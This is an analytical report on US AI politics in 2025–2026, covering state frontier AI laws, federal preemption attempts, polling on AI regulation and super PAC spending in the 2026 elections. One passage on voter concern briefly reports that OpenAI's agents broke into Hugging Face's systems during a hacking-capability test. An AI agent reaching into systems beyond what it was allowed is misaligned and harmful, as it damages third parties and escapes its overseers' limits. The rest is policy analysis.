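That autumn, Newsom signed two California bills, one on a registry of auditors (AB 1405) and one on independent assessors (SB 813). OpenAI and Anthropic had backed both. Companies had good reasons to accept auditing by then, since Illinois had already made it compulsory and common rules for auditors would make audits more predictable. A registry also doesn't by itself require any developer to hire an auditor.

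### The change of mood in state capitals

In 2025, legislators who wanted AI rules often sounded defeated. After Virginia's governor vetoed her bill on AI discrimination, Michelle Maldonado complained to Pluribus News of "lots of coordinated effort" to block state laws. By September 2026, many legislators saw a fight with the industry as an electoral advantage, according to Politico.

PYMNTS, summarising Politico's report, gives several causes: voters had become more worried about children, jobs and data centers, legislators took federal threats against state laws less seriously, and safety groups had more money. Jeremy Kudon, an industry figure, admitted that worsening polls had also drawn lawmakers to the issue. Legislators whose bills had failed were also planning to try again. In Maryland, Senator Katie Fry Hester expected a bill on children's chatbots to do better in 2027 because people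 now thought less of technology companies.

PYMNTS reports that industry lobbyists were also changing their aims, from stopping state laws to making them consistent with one another. This could be a real concession to public opinion, or a way to keep the strictest states from going further, because an industry that has accepted SB 53 can describe any stronger law as inconsistent.

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. They came from 29 states instead of 39, although ten of the states without a new law were still in session. But legislators had introduced more bills than the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times.

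Babwah Brennen also finds that the subjects of the laws changed, with more on child safety, data centers and consumer protection. Governors of both parties were campaigning on child safety. KIOS's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) describes Hochul and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, promising very similar limits on children's use of chatbots. Hochul was campaigning on this only weeks after she had weakened the RAISE Act. Politicians get more credit for regulating what chatbots say to children than for regulating developers' risk assessments, because parents can see the chats but almost nobody sees the assessments.

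### Whether visibility or a milder text explains the results

This table's descriptions of visibility are rough because nobody measured how much attention voters paid to all of these bills before the decisions.

| Bill | Public visibility | Industry's position | Stage of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | High: at least six polls and national coverage | Anthropic cautiously in favour; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Assembly, then governor | Newsom vetoed it |
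| California SB 53 | Fairly high after the SB 1047 veto | Anthropic in favour; trade groups against | Between the committee and floor votes | Law, without audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Fairly high | Trade groups against | Governor, after passage | Law, without the ban on dangerous releases |
| Colorado AI Act | High in the state, but spread over two years | Strong lobbying and a lawsuit against | After enactment | A narrower law replaced it |
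| Utah HB 286 | Rose after the White House letter | Against, along with the White House | State senate | Sponsor withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Moderate | A trade association asked for a veto | Before introduction | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Lower: the text arrived as an amendment | OpenAI wanted a law matching other states' | Legislature | Law, with annual audits |
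| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Lower: rules about auditors | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Unclear | Law |

Public attention alone doesn't predict these outcomes well. SB 1047 probably attracted more attention than any of the other bills and still failed, while the bills on auditors passed with much less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also lost their strongest requirements despite public attention.

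Milder bills are more likely to become law, at least when they concern frontier models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a successor that required much less. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after its sponsors agreed to remove the ban. None of the frontier laws now in force stops a developer from releasing a model it considers safe, and each has been welcomed by at least one leading developer.

But the companies' acceptance may be a result of these laws as well as a cause. OpenAI had more reason to speak well of SB 53 after Newsom signed it than before. Anthropic's cautious support wasn't enough to save SB 1047, and SB 5 became law over a trade association's objections. Utah's bill was about as mild as SB 53 and failed anyway, which suggests that mild wording doesn't help a bill much when a president from the legislature's own party opposes it.

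Public pressure may matter more for whether a subject comes back. In California, Newsom promised in his veto message to keep working on the issue, and a successor bill passed within a year, even though legislators had other things to do and the companies hadn't changed their minds. Audits, which California dropped in 2025, also came back when Illinois adopted them in 2026, by which time legislators were more confident that voters were on their side. The timing is only suggestive, because Anthropic's money and the sponsors' persistence could also explain why these proposals returned.

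Massachusetts could provide a better test. Its legislators are considering a safety bill that may be stronger than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to PYMNTS. If they pass it with a duty that both OpenAI and Anthropic oppose, and the governor leaves that duty in, it will be the first frontier AI law that company acceptance can't explain.

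## The attempts to override state AI laws from Washington

A single act of Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and any that Massachusetts passes. Industry has sought such a statute since early 2025, arguing that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in different states. It came closest with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. Voters weren't the only people pressing senators, so the vote is weaker evidence that public pressure defeats lobbying than it first seems.

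### Who asked for a moratorium

The idea appears to come from Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon help fund. That December, a House task force co-chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, suggested pairing preemption with a strong federal standard. According to Obsolete, Obernolte told a conference two months later that "we can't preempt something with nothing". He nevertheless became a leading supporter of the moratorium, which proposed to preempt state laws with little to replace them.

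When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all asked the federal government to override state AI laws. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework, though OpenAI's version would have been voluntary. The trade group TechNet proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed, which came closest to what Congress later considered. Anthropic belongs to TechNet but didn't mention overriding state laws in its own comments, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the moratorium proposed in Congress "far too blunt an instrument".

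The moratorium in Congress went further than most of these requests, because it covered state AI regulation in general without replacing it. An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that larger companies also wanted it but were afraid of looking greedy. This is only one person's account, and Andreessen Horowitz had asked in its comments only for preemption of state restrictions on developing models. By June, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for the moratorium, according to Financial Times reporting that Obsolete cites. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, was also spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting it.

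### How it got into a budget bill

Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main tax and spending bill, because budget reconciliation bills like it need only a simple majority in the Senate, not the usual 60 votes. The bill passed the House by a single vote in May 2025.

The Senate's Byrd rule requires everything in a reconciliation bill to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to satisfy the rule by tying the moratorium to $500 million in new money for BEAD, a federal programme that pays to extend internet access. States that wanted the new money would have to stop regulating AI. Many insiders still expected the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, to reject the clause, but she accepted it.

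A state that took any of the new money would also put its share of BEAD's existing $42.5 billion at risk. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculates that Montana's share was worth 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's only 0.3 per cent. The moratorium was therefore badly designed for its purpose, because the states most likely to pass strict AI laws could easily turn the money down, while poorer Republican states would have found it hard to refuse.

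### What turned senators against it

Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium. So did the conservative House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups organised by Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy. About 260 state legislators from both parties signed a letter against it, and parent-led child safety groups also lobbied against it.

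Opponents needed four Republicans to remove the clause if every Democrat voted with them. Three Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Josh Hawley of Missouri, reportedly signed a letter asking their leader to take it out, and two others had expressed concerns. Cruz then offered a compromise, apparently to win Blackburn back. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the Institute for Law & AI thought the amendment would probably fail to protect the intended laws.

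Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day. The Senate removed the moratorium early on 1 July 2025, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Supporters of the moratorium had no reason to go on record for a clause that was certain to lose, so the 99 to 1 margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the idea. The main thing to explain is why four or five Republicans broke with their party.

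One explanation is that Republicans who opposed the moratorium were defending their states' powers. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that its Republican critics fell into two groups. Hawley and others disliked giving large technology companies special treatment, while people such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to Congress taking power from the states. On this account, constituents' calls and letters may not have mattered much.

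The two kinds of pressure are hard to separate because governors and attorneys general depend on the same voters as senators. A governor who complains that Congress would void a law against deepfakes may be passing on what constituents want, protecting the governor's own authority, or both. In the next preemption fight, in June 2026, 203 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, opposed a House draft that would have replaced some state laws with federal duties on AI developers. They feared that courts would read the draft too broadly, and complained that it would limit what legislators could do while AI was advancing quickly. State politicians seem to care about keeping their powers even when Congress offers federal rules in return.

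Blackburn's later conduct suggests that she didn't object to preemption in principle. By June 2026 she was working with the White House on a package that would override some state AI laws. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), her spokesperson said it included protections for "kids, creators, and communities", among them age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. In 2025 she probably wanted federal protection for children and performers in exchange for her support, which the moratorium didn't offer. Parents' groups and Tennessee's music industry wanted much the same things. They count as constituents, but they are organised groups that didn't have to show her that most voters were watching.

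Party leaders also had a practical reason to drop the moratorium, since few Republicans would have risked the president's most important bill to save it. If the Senate changed the bill, it would go back to the House, where it had passed by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she would vote against it if the moratorium was still there.

Political cover explains much of the moratorium's defeat, although much of that cover came from other politicians. A Republican senator who voted against the moratorium could say that Republican governors opposed it too. National Democrats had helped kill California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the consultant thought industry had made it harder for them to oppose AI regulation again by attaching preemption to Trump's bill. Public attention also mattered, because the clause had entered the bill quietly and became indefensible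 within weeks of people noticing it. It is much less clear how many senators were weighing letters from constituents.

### The defence bill, and what the president could do alone

Supporters next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Some Republicans wanted exceptions for state laws that protect children or prevent fraud, an issue Cruz had failed to resolve in June. The clause was out of the bill by the end of the year, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

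Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order can make a state law more expensive to keep, though it can't repeal it. This one told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the BEAD money that doesn't go towards building networks, as Broadband Breakfast reports. This resembled the condition the Senate had removed five months earlier. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

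The order didn't stop New York or Illinois from later enacting their frontier laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published six months after the order, reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, although they enacted slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

The administration had more success where state leaders already had doubts. In Colorado, the Justice Department's intervention in court may have sped up the replacement of the state's AI law, though Governor Polis had long wanted a milder one. Utah's safety bill failed after the White House sent a letter opposing it. The letter relied on the president's influence over his own party rather than on legal authority.

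The administration's later moves have had less effect. In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress hasn't passed one, so the framework has displaced no state law.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so. Colorado had signed its replacement law seven weeks earlier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has consistently opposed preemption, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Even a final version would mainly describe how the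 commission reads the law, and courts could disagree.

### One legislator under pressure

Obernolte had more success when he offered something in return for preemption. He spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had helped convince her.

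The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and let licensed outside auditors check them every six months. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

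Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Representative Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Hendrix lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters.

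Much of the pressure focused on Trahan. While she was still negotiating, more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters had signed the petition that Billen and other campaigners promoted. Even if all of them lived in her district, they would be about half a per cent of its population. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the petition's sponsors, also paid for advertisements in the state. Its president, Brad Carson, co-founded the Public First network that Anthropic helps to fund, so money from the industry's own dispute may have helped pay for some of this apparent voter pressure. On 17 June a coalition of Massachusetts groups, including local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, asked her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

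### What the district polls asked

The Tech Oversight Project, which was leading a coalition against the bill, paid for a poll in each sponsor's district. Public Policy Polling, which mostly works for Democrats, conducted the polls. The Tech Oversight Project published the results in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

| | California 23rd (Obernolte) | Massachusetts 3rd (Trahan) |
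|---|---|---|
| Dates, 2026 | 14–15 May | 19–20 May |
| Likely voters surveyed | 866 | 637 |
| Margin of error | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening them | 43% | 58% |
| Opposed weakening chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening them | 53% | 66% |

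The announcement paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them, and repeatedly describes the sponsors' plan as an effort to "weaken" AI laws. Few people will say they favour weaker protection from catastrophe. Trahan would have described the plan as moving the rules to the federal level and adding audits, and a poll with that wording might well have found support. Wording greatly changed the results of the SB 1047 polls. These surveys also finished two weeks before the draft came out, so voters couldn't have been judging its text.

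One Massachusetts question asked about Trahan backing policies supported by technology executives who were funding "President Trump's ballroom and campaign". Even with that wording, only 51 per cent of respondents had serious concerns.

The answers about candidates come closer to measuring salience, but respondents can tell a pollster "less likely" without changing their vote. A Democrat in Massachusetts can be less likely to support Trahan because of this bill and still vote for her against any Republican. The polls were more useful as a warning of what a challenger might say in an advertisement.

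### How the bill changed

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules it would displace | Laws specifically about developing AI models | Duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only rules less protective than the federal ones |
| Effect on stronger state frontier laws | Federal rules replace them for three years | Federal rules replace them, with no end date | They survive |
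| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced on 23 July | Summary without bill text |

Trahan and Obernolte split the draft into several bills, and the safety part became the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the act's preemption clause bars "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. It also says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although "new" could suggest that laws already in force would survive. States would clearly keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people use AI.

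Opponents of preemption got a narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act, but it was permanent. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the changes but objected that state rules would lapse immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to set up. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

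The July bill was in some ways much tougher than the state laws. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. None of the three state laws gives anyone the power to suspend a model's development or release. A voter who mainly feared a catastrophe could reasonably have preferred the FRONTIER Act, even with its preemption clause, to the state laws the petition defended.

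On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that switched to floor preemption. If a federal law kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for reporting most safety incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline should survive under a floor, whereas the earlier versions would have overridden it.

### Whether constituents or the election moved Trahan

The July changes came more than three months before the election, so the Democratic victory can't explain them, although Trahan may have expected it. Her office gives most of the credit to expert critics. It says in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the sponsors spent seven weeks on feedback and rewrote the clause to answer the objections of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which then endorsed the bill. Politicians would rather credit good arguments than pressure from a petition, so we shouldn't fully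 trust this account, but the change closely matches what Public Knowledge had asked for.

The election better explains the move to a floor. The petitioners, advertisers and Massachusetts groups made their case in May and June, but the July bill still overrode stronger state laws. Before the election, Trahan needed Republican votes to pass anything, and preemption was Obernolte's condition for a deal. Afterwards, her party was about to take control of the House. Axios had suggested in June that a Democratic House would probably write its own AI framework, with fewer concessions on preemption.

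Trahan also had a rival in Lieu. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that he said on 9 November he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, and that he was drafting an alternative that treated them as a floor. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, and Trahan published her outline the next day. If she had kept the ceiling, she would have risked losing control of the issue to a party leader who had already rejected her first draft.

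A majority in Obernolte's district also opposed the plan as the pollsters described it, but he hadn't signed on to the floor by the end of November. Comparing him with Trahan suggests that party mattered more than district opinion. The comparison is rough because campaigners aimed their petition and advertisements at Trahan, and fewer of Obernolte's constituents said the issue would affect their vote.

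The campaign probably still influenced what Trahan changed. Carson complained in June that she would turn a floor into a ceiling, so by November she knew which concession her critics wanted. Voters also contributed through the election itself, but most of them lived outside Massachusetts and were choosing between parties on many issues. That is a different kind of pressure from 3,800 people asking their representative to change a clause.

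The concession may also have carried little risk. A floor bill could pass the House with Democratic votes alone, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and companies have less reason to fight hard over a bill that is unlikely to become law. Trahan's commitment to the floor will be clearer if Republicans offer to pass the rest of the bill in exchange for removing it.

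### Where preemption stood in December 2026

No federal law had overridden the state frontier laws by early December 2026. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

In September, Obernolte told an audience of broadband companies that he wanted a committee hearing on the bill in November, and that Congress could combine the package for a House vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes him calling the process "frustratingly slow". This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed expires. After that, Obernolte will be in the minority and will have to decide whether to support a bill that leaves California's stricter rules in place.

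Industry has at least softened its language. CCIA's Matt Schruers said on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted a consistent national approach. A federal floor wouldn't give them that, because states could still pass stricter laws. Congress would also have to decide who judges whether a state law is "more protective". Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but audit requirements are harder. Illinois's auditors check whether a company keeps its promises, while the FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. Companies and states could litigate for years over which protects people more.

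None of the speakers on that panel expected a comprehensive law soon. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect the president to sign one within a year, and that Utah's Doug Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one in that time.

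## Whether voters or super PACs decided AI races in 2026

The 2026 election strengthened opponents of preemption in Congress, and it was the first in which rival AI super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars. The results are a poor test of pro-regulation campaigners' later claim that voters had overcome the industry's spending. Voters certainly turned against data centers, but most of the AI money went into party primaries and safe seats, and Democrats did well across the country for many other reasons.

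### What voters told pollsters

Support for AI rules was broad well before the campaign. Besides the 80 per cent in Gallup's 2025 poll who would accept slower development, 68 per cent of Americans in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) wanted government to regulate AI for public safety. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults, and 65 per cent said government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of registered voters in a May Fox News poll called AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

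Rankings measure salience better than answers like these. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people and found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more over the year than any other issue. In Navigator's polling, the share of people naming AI as a priority tripled, but only from 7 to 21 per cent.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Only 23 per cent said "crucial", while 33 per cent said "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. That article says the question was about data centers alone, while other outlets say it also covered AI, so it is unclear which subject voters had in mind. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all worried voters more. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the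 2026 elections* (2026) likewise calls data centers a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue".

### Data centers, jobs and fear of catastrophe

Most of the objections to data centers were local. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed having one built in their community. When asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. One person in this last group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is about as close as the answers came to a demand for AI safety law.

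Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans feared AI would cost them or someone they live with a job, with little difference by age, gender or education. Concern about children also crosses party lines, according to PYMNTS.

Many people also fear losing control of AI, at least when a pollster raises the possibility. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 67 per cent said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately couldn't control, though respondents could have had anything from unemployment to extinction in mind. A legislator who read these polls could reasonably conclude that limiting data centers or protecting jobs would please more voters than making developers report safety incidents.

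Opinions about data centers and AI are partly related, though. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good, a group that includes most voters, tend to oppose a local data center, while people who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Some voters may have opposed data centers as a way to object to the whole AI industry, since data centers are the only part of it they can see.

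Concern may also have grown because of a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit (2026) lists "a series of AI-enabled cyber hacks" beside data centers among the reasons Americans grew more worried that year. But the Annenberg and Fox polls had found strong support for regulation before the breach. It is also unclear whether concern reached a new peak in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, returning to about its 2023 level. Measuring the effect of the breach would require a poll that asked the same question shortly before and after it.

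### Forty-one local votes

In some places, people could vote directly on data centers. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. The other measures included bans, energy limits, moratoriums and advisory votes.

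Trackers disagree about the total, partly because it isn't clear what to count. For example, The Conversation's list includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so their 40 wins out of 41 overstate how well they would do in a typical town. Still, national polls also show opposition, and Republicans' views changed sharply. The New Republic's *Trump?* reports that their net support for data centers in their own communities fell from plus 36 points in July 2025 to minus 30 in August 2026.

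These votes are good evidence that the public can beat a wealthy industry when it can see the issue and decide it directly. But few voters know what frontier developers promise in their safety frameworks, and they usually have to rely on legislators to care about those promises for them.

### The industry's plan

Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesperson. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes this as a message to other politicians not to oppose the crypto lobby.

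Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the network's mission, which is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and "those who support that agenda". The second phrase is the threat to legislators. To carry out that threat, the main super PAC funds Think Big, which deals with Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which deals with Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads.

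The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026). Besides the Brockmans' $25 million, it received $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz that year. The main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million, though pledges and money held by affiliates could account for the difference. The larger figure is more useful for frightening legislators, and donors pay nothing on a pledge until it is collected. Brockman dropped his second pledge amid objections from OpenAI's employees, and another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again.

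Crypto was a poor precedent for AI. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas anger about AI was spreading quickly in both parties. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, could attack a senator without reminding many voters of something they disliked, while an AI super PAC had to worry that voters would ask who was paying.

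Most of the more than 175 advertisements collected by the Tech Oversight Project don't discuss AI, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of the first praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and, on technology, mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". The other side did much the same. An AI-funded advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, simply repeats President Trump's praise of her (ArcaMax, 2026).

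An advertisement that never mentions AI avoids much of the loss of votes that Denzau and Munger described, because the candidate learns who paid for it but most voters don't.

### Money for the other side, and for the states

Public First has a similar structure to Leading the Future. It includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, along with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and a bipartisan super PAC also called Public First. Jenkins reports that Anthropic's contributions had grown from $20 million to $40 million by August, half of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised.

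According to HR NEWS, Anthropic gave money to Public First on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit sent almost $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026. If the condition held, this money came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. But the condition only partly separates Anthropic from the elections, because when one donor pays for a group's staff and policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave a combined total of more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC.

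Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 specifically to oppose Leading the Future. The group says its backers include union members, AI safety researchers and current and former OpenAI employees. It was much smaller than Public First but more willing to attack, spending over $1 million against each of two congressional candidates, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

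Meta concentrated on state elections, whose winners could write AI laws. Jenkins cites New York Times reporting that Meta's committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for legislative races in California, which passed SB 53. Leading the Future also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures.

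Counts of who won seats in Congress omit state legislative races. This is a serious gap because every frontier AI safety law so far has come from a state, and state legislative candidates usually need far less money than candidates for Congress. Spending of $500,000 could be minor in a Senate campaign but could pay for most of the advertising in a state house race.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running in New York's 12th congressional district, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. He faced several rivals in the June 2026 primary and lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 per cent to 35.

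| Outside spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Against Bores or for Lasher** | **About $18m** |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8m |
| Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | $10m |
| **For Bores** | **About $19m** |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | $13m |
| You Can Push Back (funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto executive) | $3.3m |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and people linked to AI safety) | $2.5m |
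| Guardrails Alliance | $0.3m |

Most of these figures come from Transformer, and the Guardrails Alliance figure comes from Jenkins. NDTV Profit later put Public First's share at $15 million. On either figure, AI safety groups outspent Leading the Future by about two to one and lost. But Bloomberg's $10 million made spending on the two sides nearly equal, so the loss is not strong evidence against the influence of money.

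Lasher had advantages besides money. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman and his former mentor, endorsed him, as did Governor Hochul. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chances at 10 per cent and Lasher's at 61. On the day before the vote, they put Bores at 31 per cent and Lasher at 68. Bores had therefore gained mostly at the expense of the other candidates.

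Bores said the attacks had "served to elevate the issue of AI", and many observers thought they helped him. If they did, Leading the Future can't also take credit for his defeat. An April poll had him nine points behind, and the May polls put the gap at four points or less. But his supporters had also begun spending, and he was getting national press coverage, so nobody can say how much the attacks, the spending and the coverage each contributed. Much of the money supporting him arrived late, and he lost by about four points, so there is little sign that the final advertising changed many votes.

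The result also did little for the industry's policy aims. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Lasher telling both AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher also supported a national moratorium on building data centers, which Leading the Future's donors did not want. But Congress missed out on a member who had written an AI safety law and would have spent much of his time on another. If Hall and Deardorff are right that legislators' effort is scarce, replacing an expert with someone who merely agrees with him still makes a strong federal law less likely.

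Other legislators could draw opposite lessons from the race, because someone who writes an AI safety law may attract $8 million of hostile advertising but also $19 million of support. The support is less dependable. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress doubted that there would be another contest like it soon, and a state legislator with less national appeal than Bores might attract only the hostile advertising.

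### Three authors of AI bills who won

Doug Fiefia of Utah did better than Bores, beating a state senator whom Leading the Future supported. His win is encouraging for legislators who worry about being targeted, but it is a limited test of the network's influence. The network concentrated on Congress, and its help for a state candidate could be little more than an endorsement. Personal reputation also counts for a lot in a two-person race in a small district. Fiefia's victory mainly shows that an incumbent can lose even with the network's support.

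Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the US House. So did Manny Rutinel, who made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign and whom NDTV Profit describes as an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both candidates. It transferred $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

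Neither result shows voters overcoming an industry attack. Transformer reported that, as of late June, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. The network had promised to go after legislators who regulated AI, but by then it hadn't opposed Wiener, who wrote the country's best-known AI safety bills. Perhaps it thought he would win anyway, or it had learned from the Bores campaign that an attack could backfire. Either way, the threat looks less frightening to the next legislator who considers sponsoring an AI bill.

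### The results in November

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | A light federal framework | Stricter rules, and no preemption without federal safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Share | 85% | 59% |

NDTV Profit published the totals a few days after the vote. Leading the Future appears to have done much better, but it mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway.

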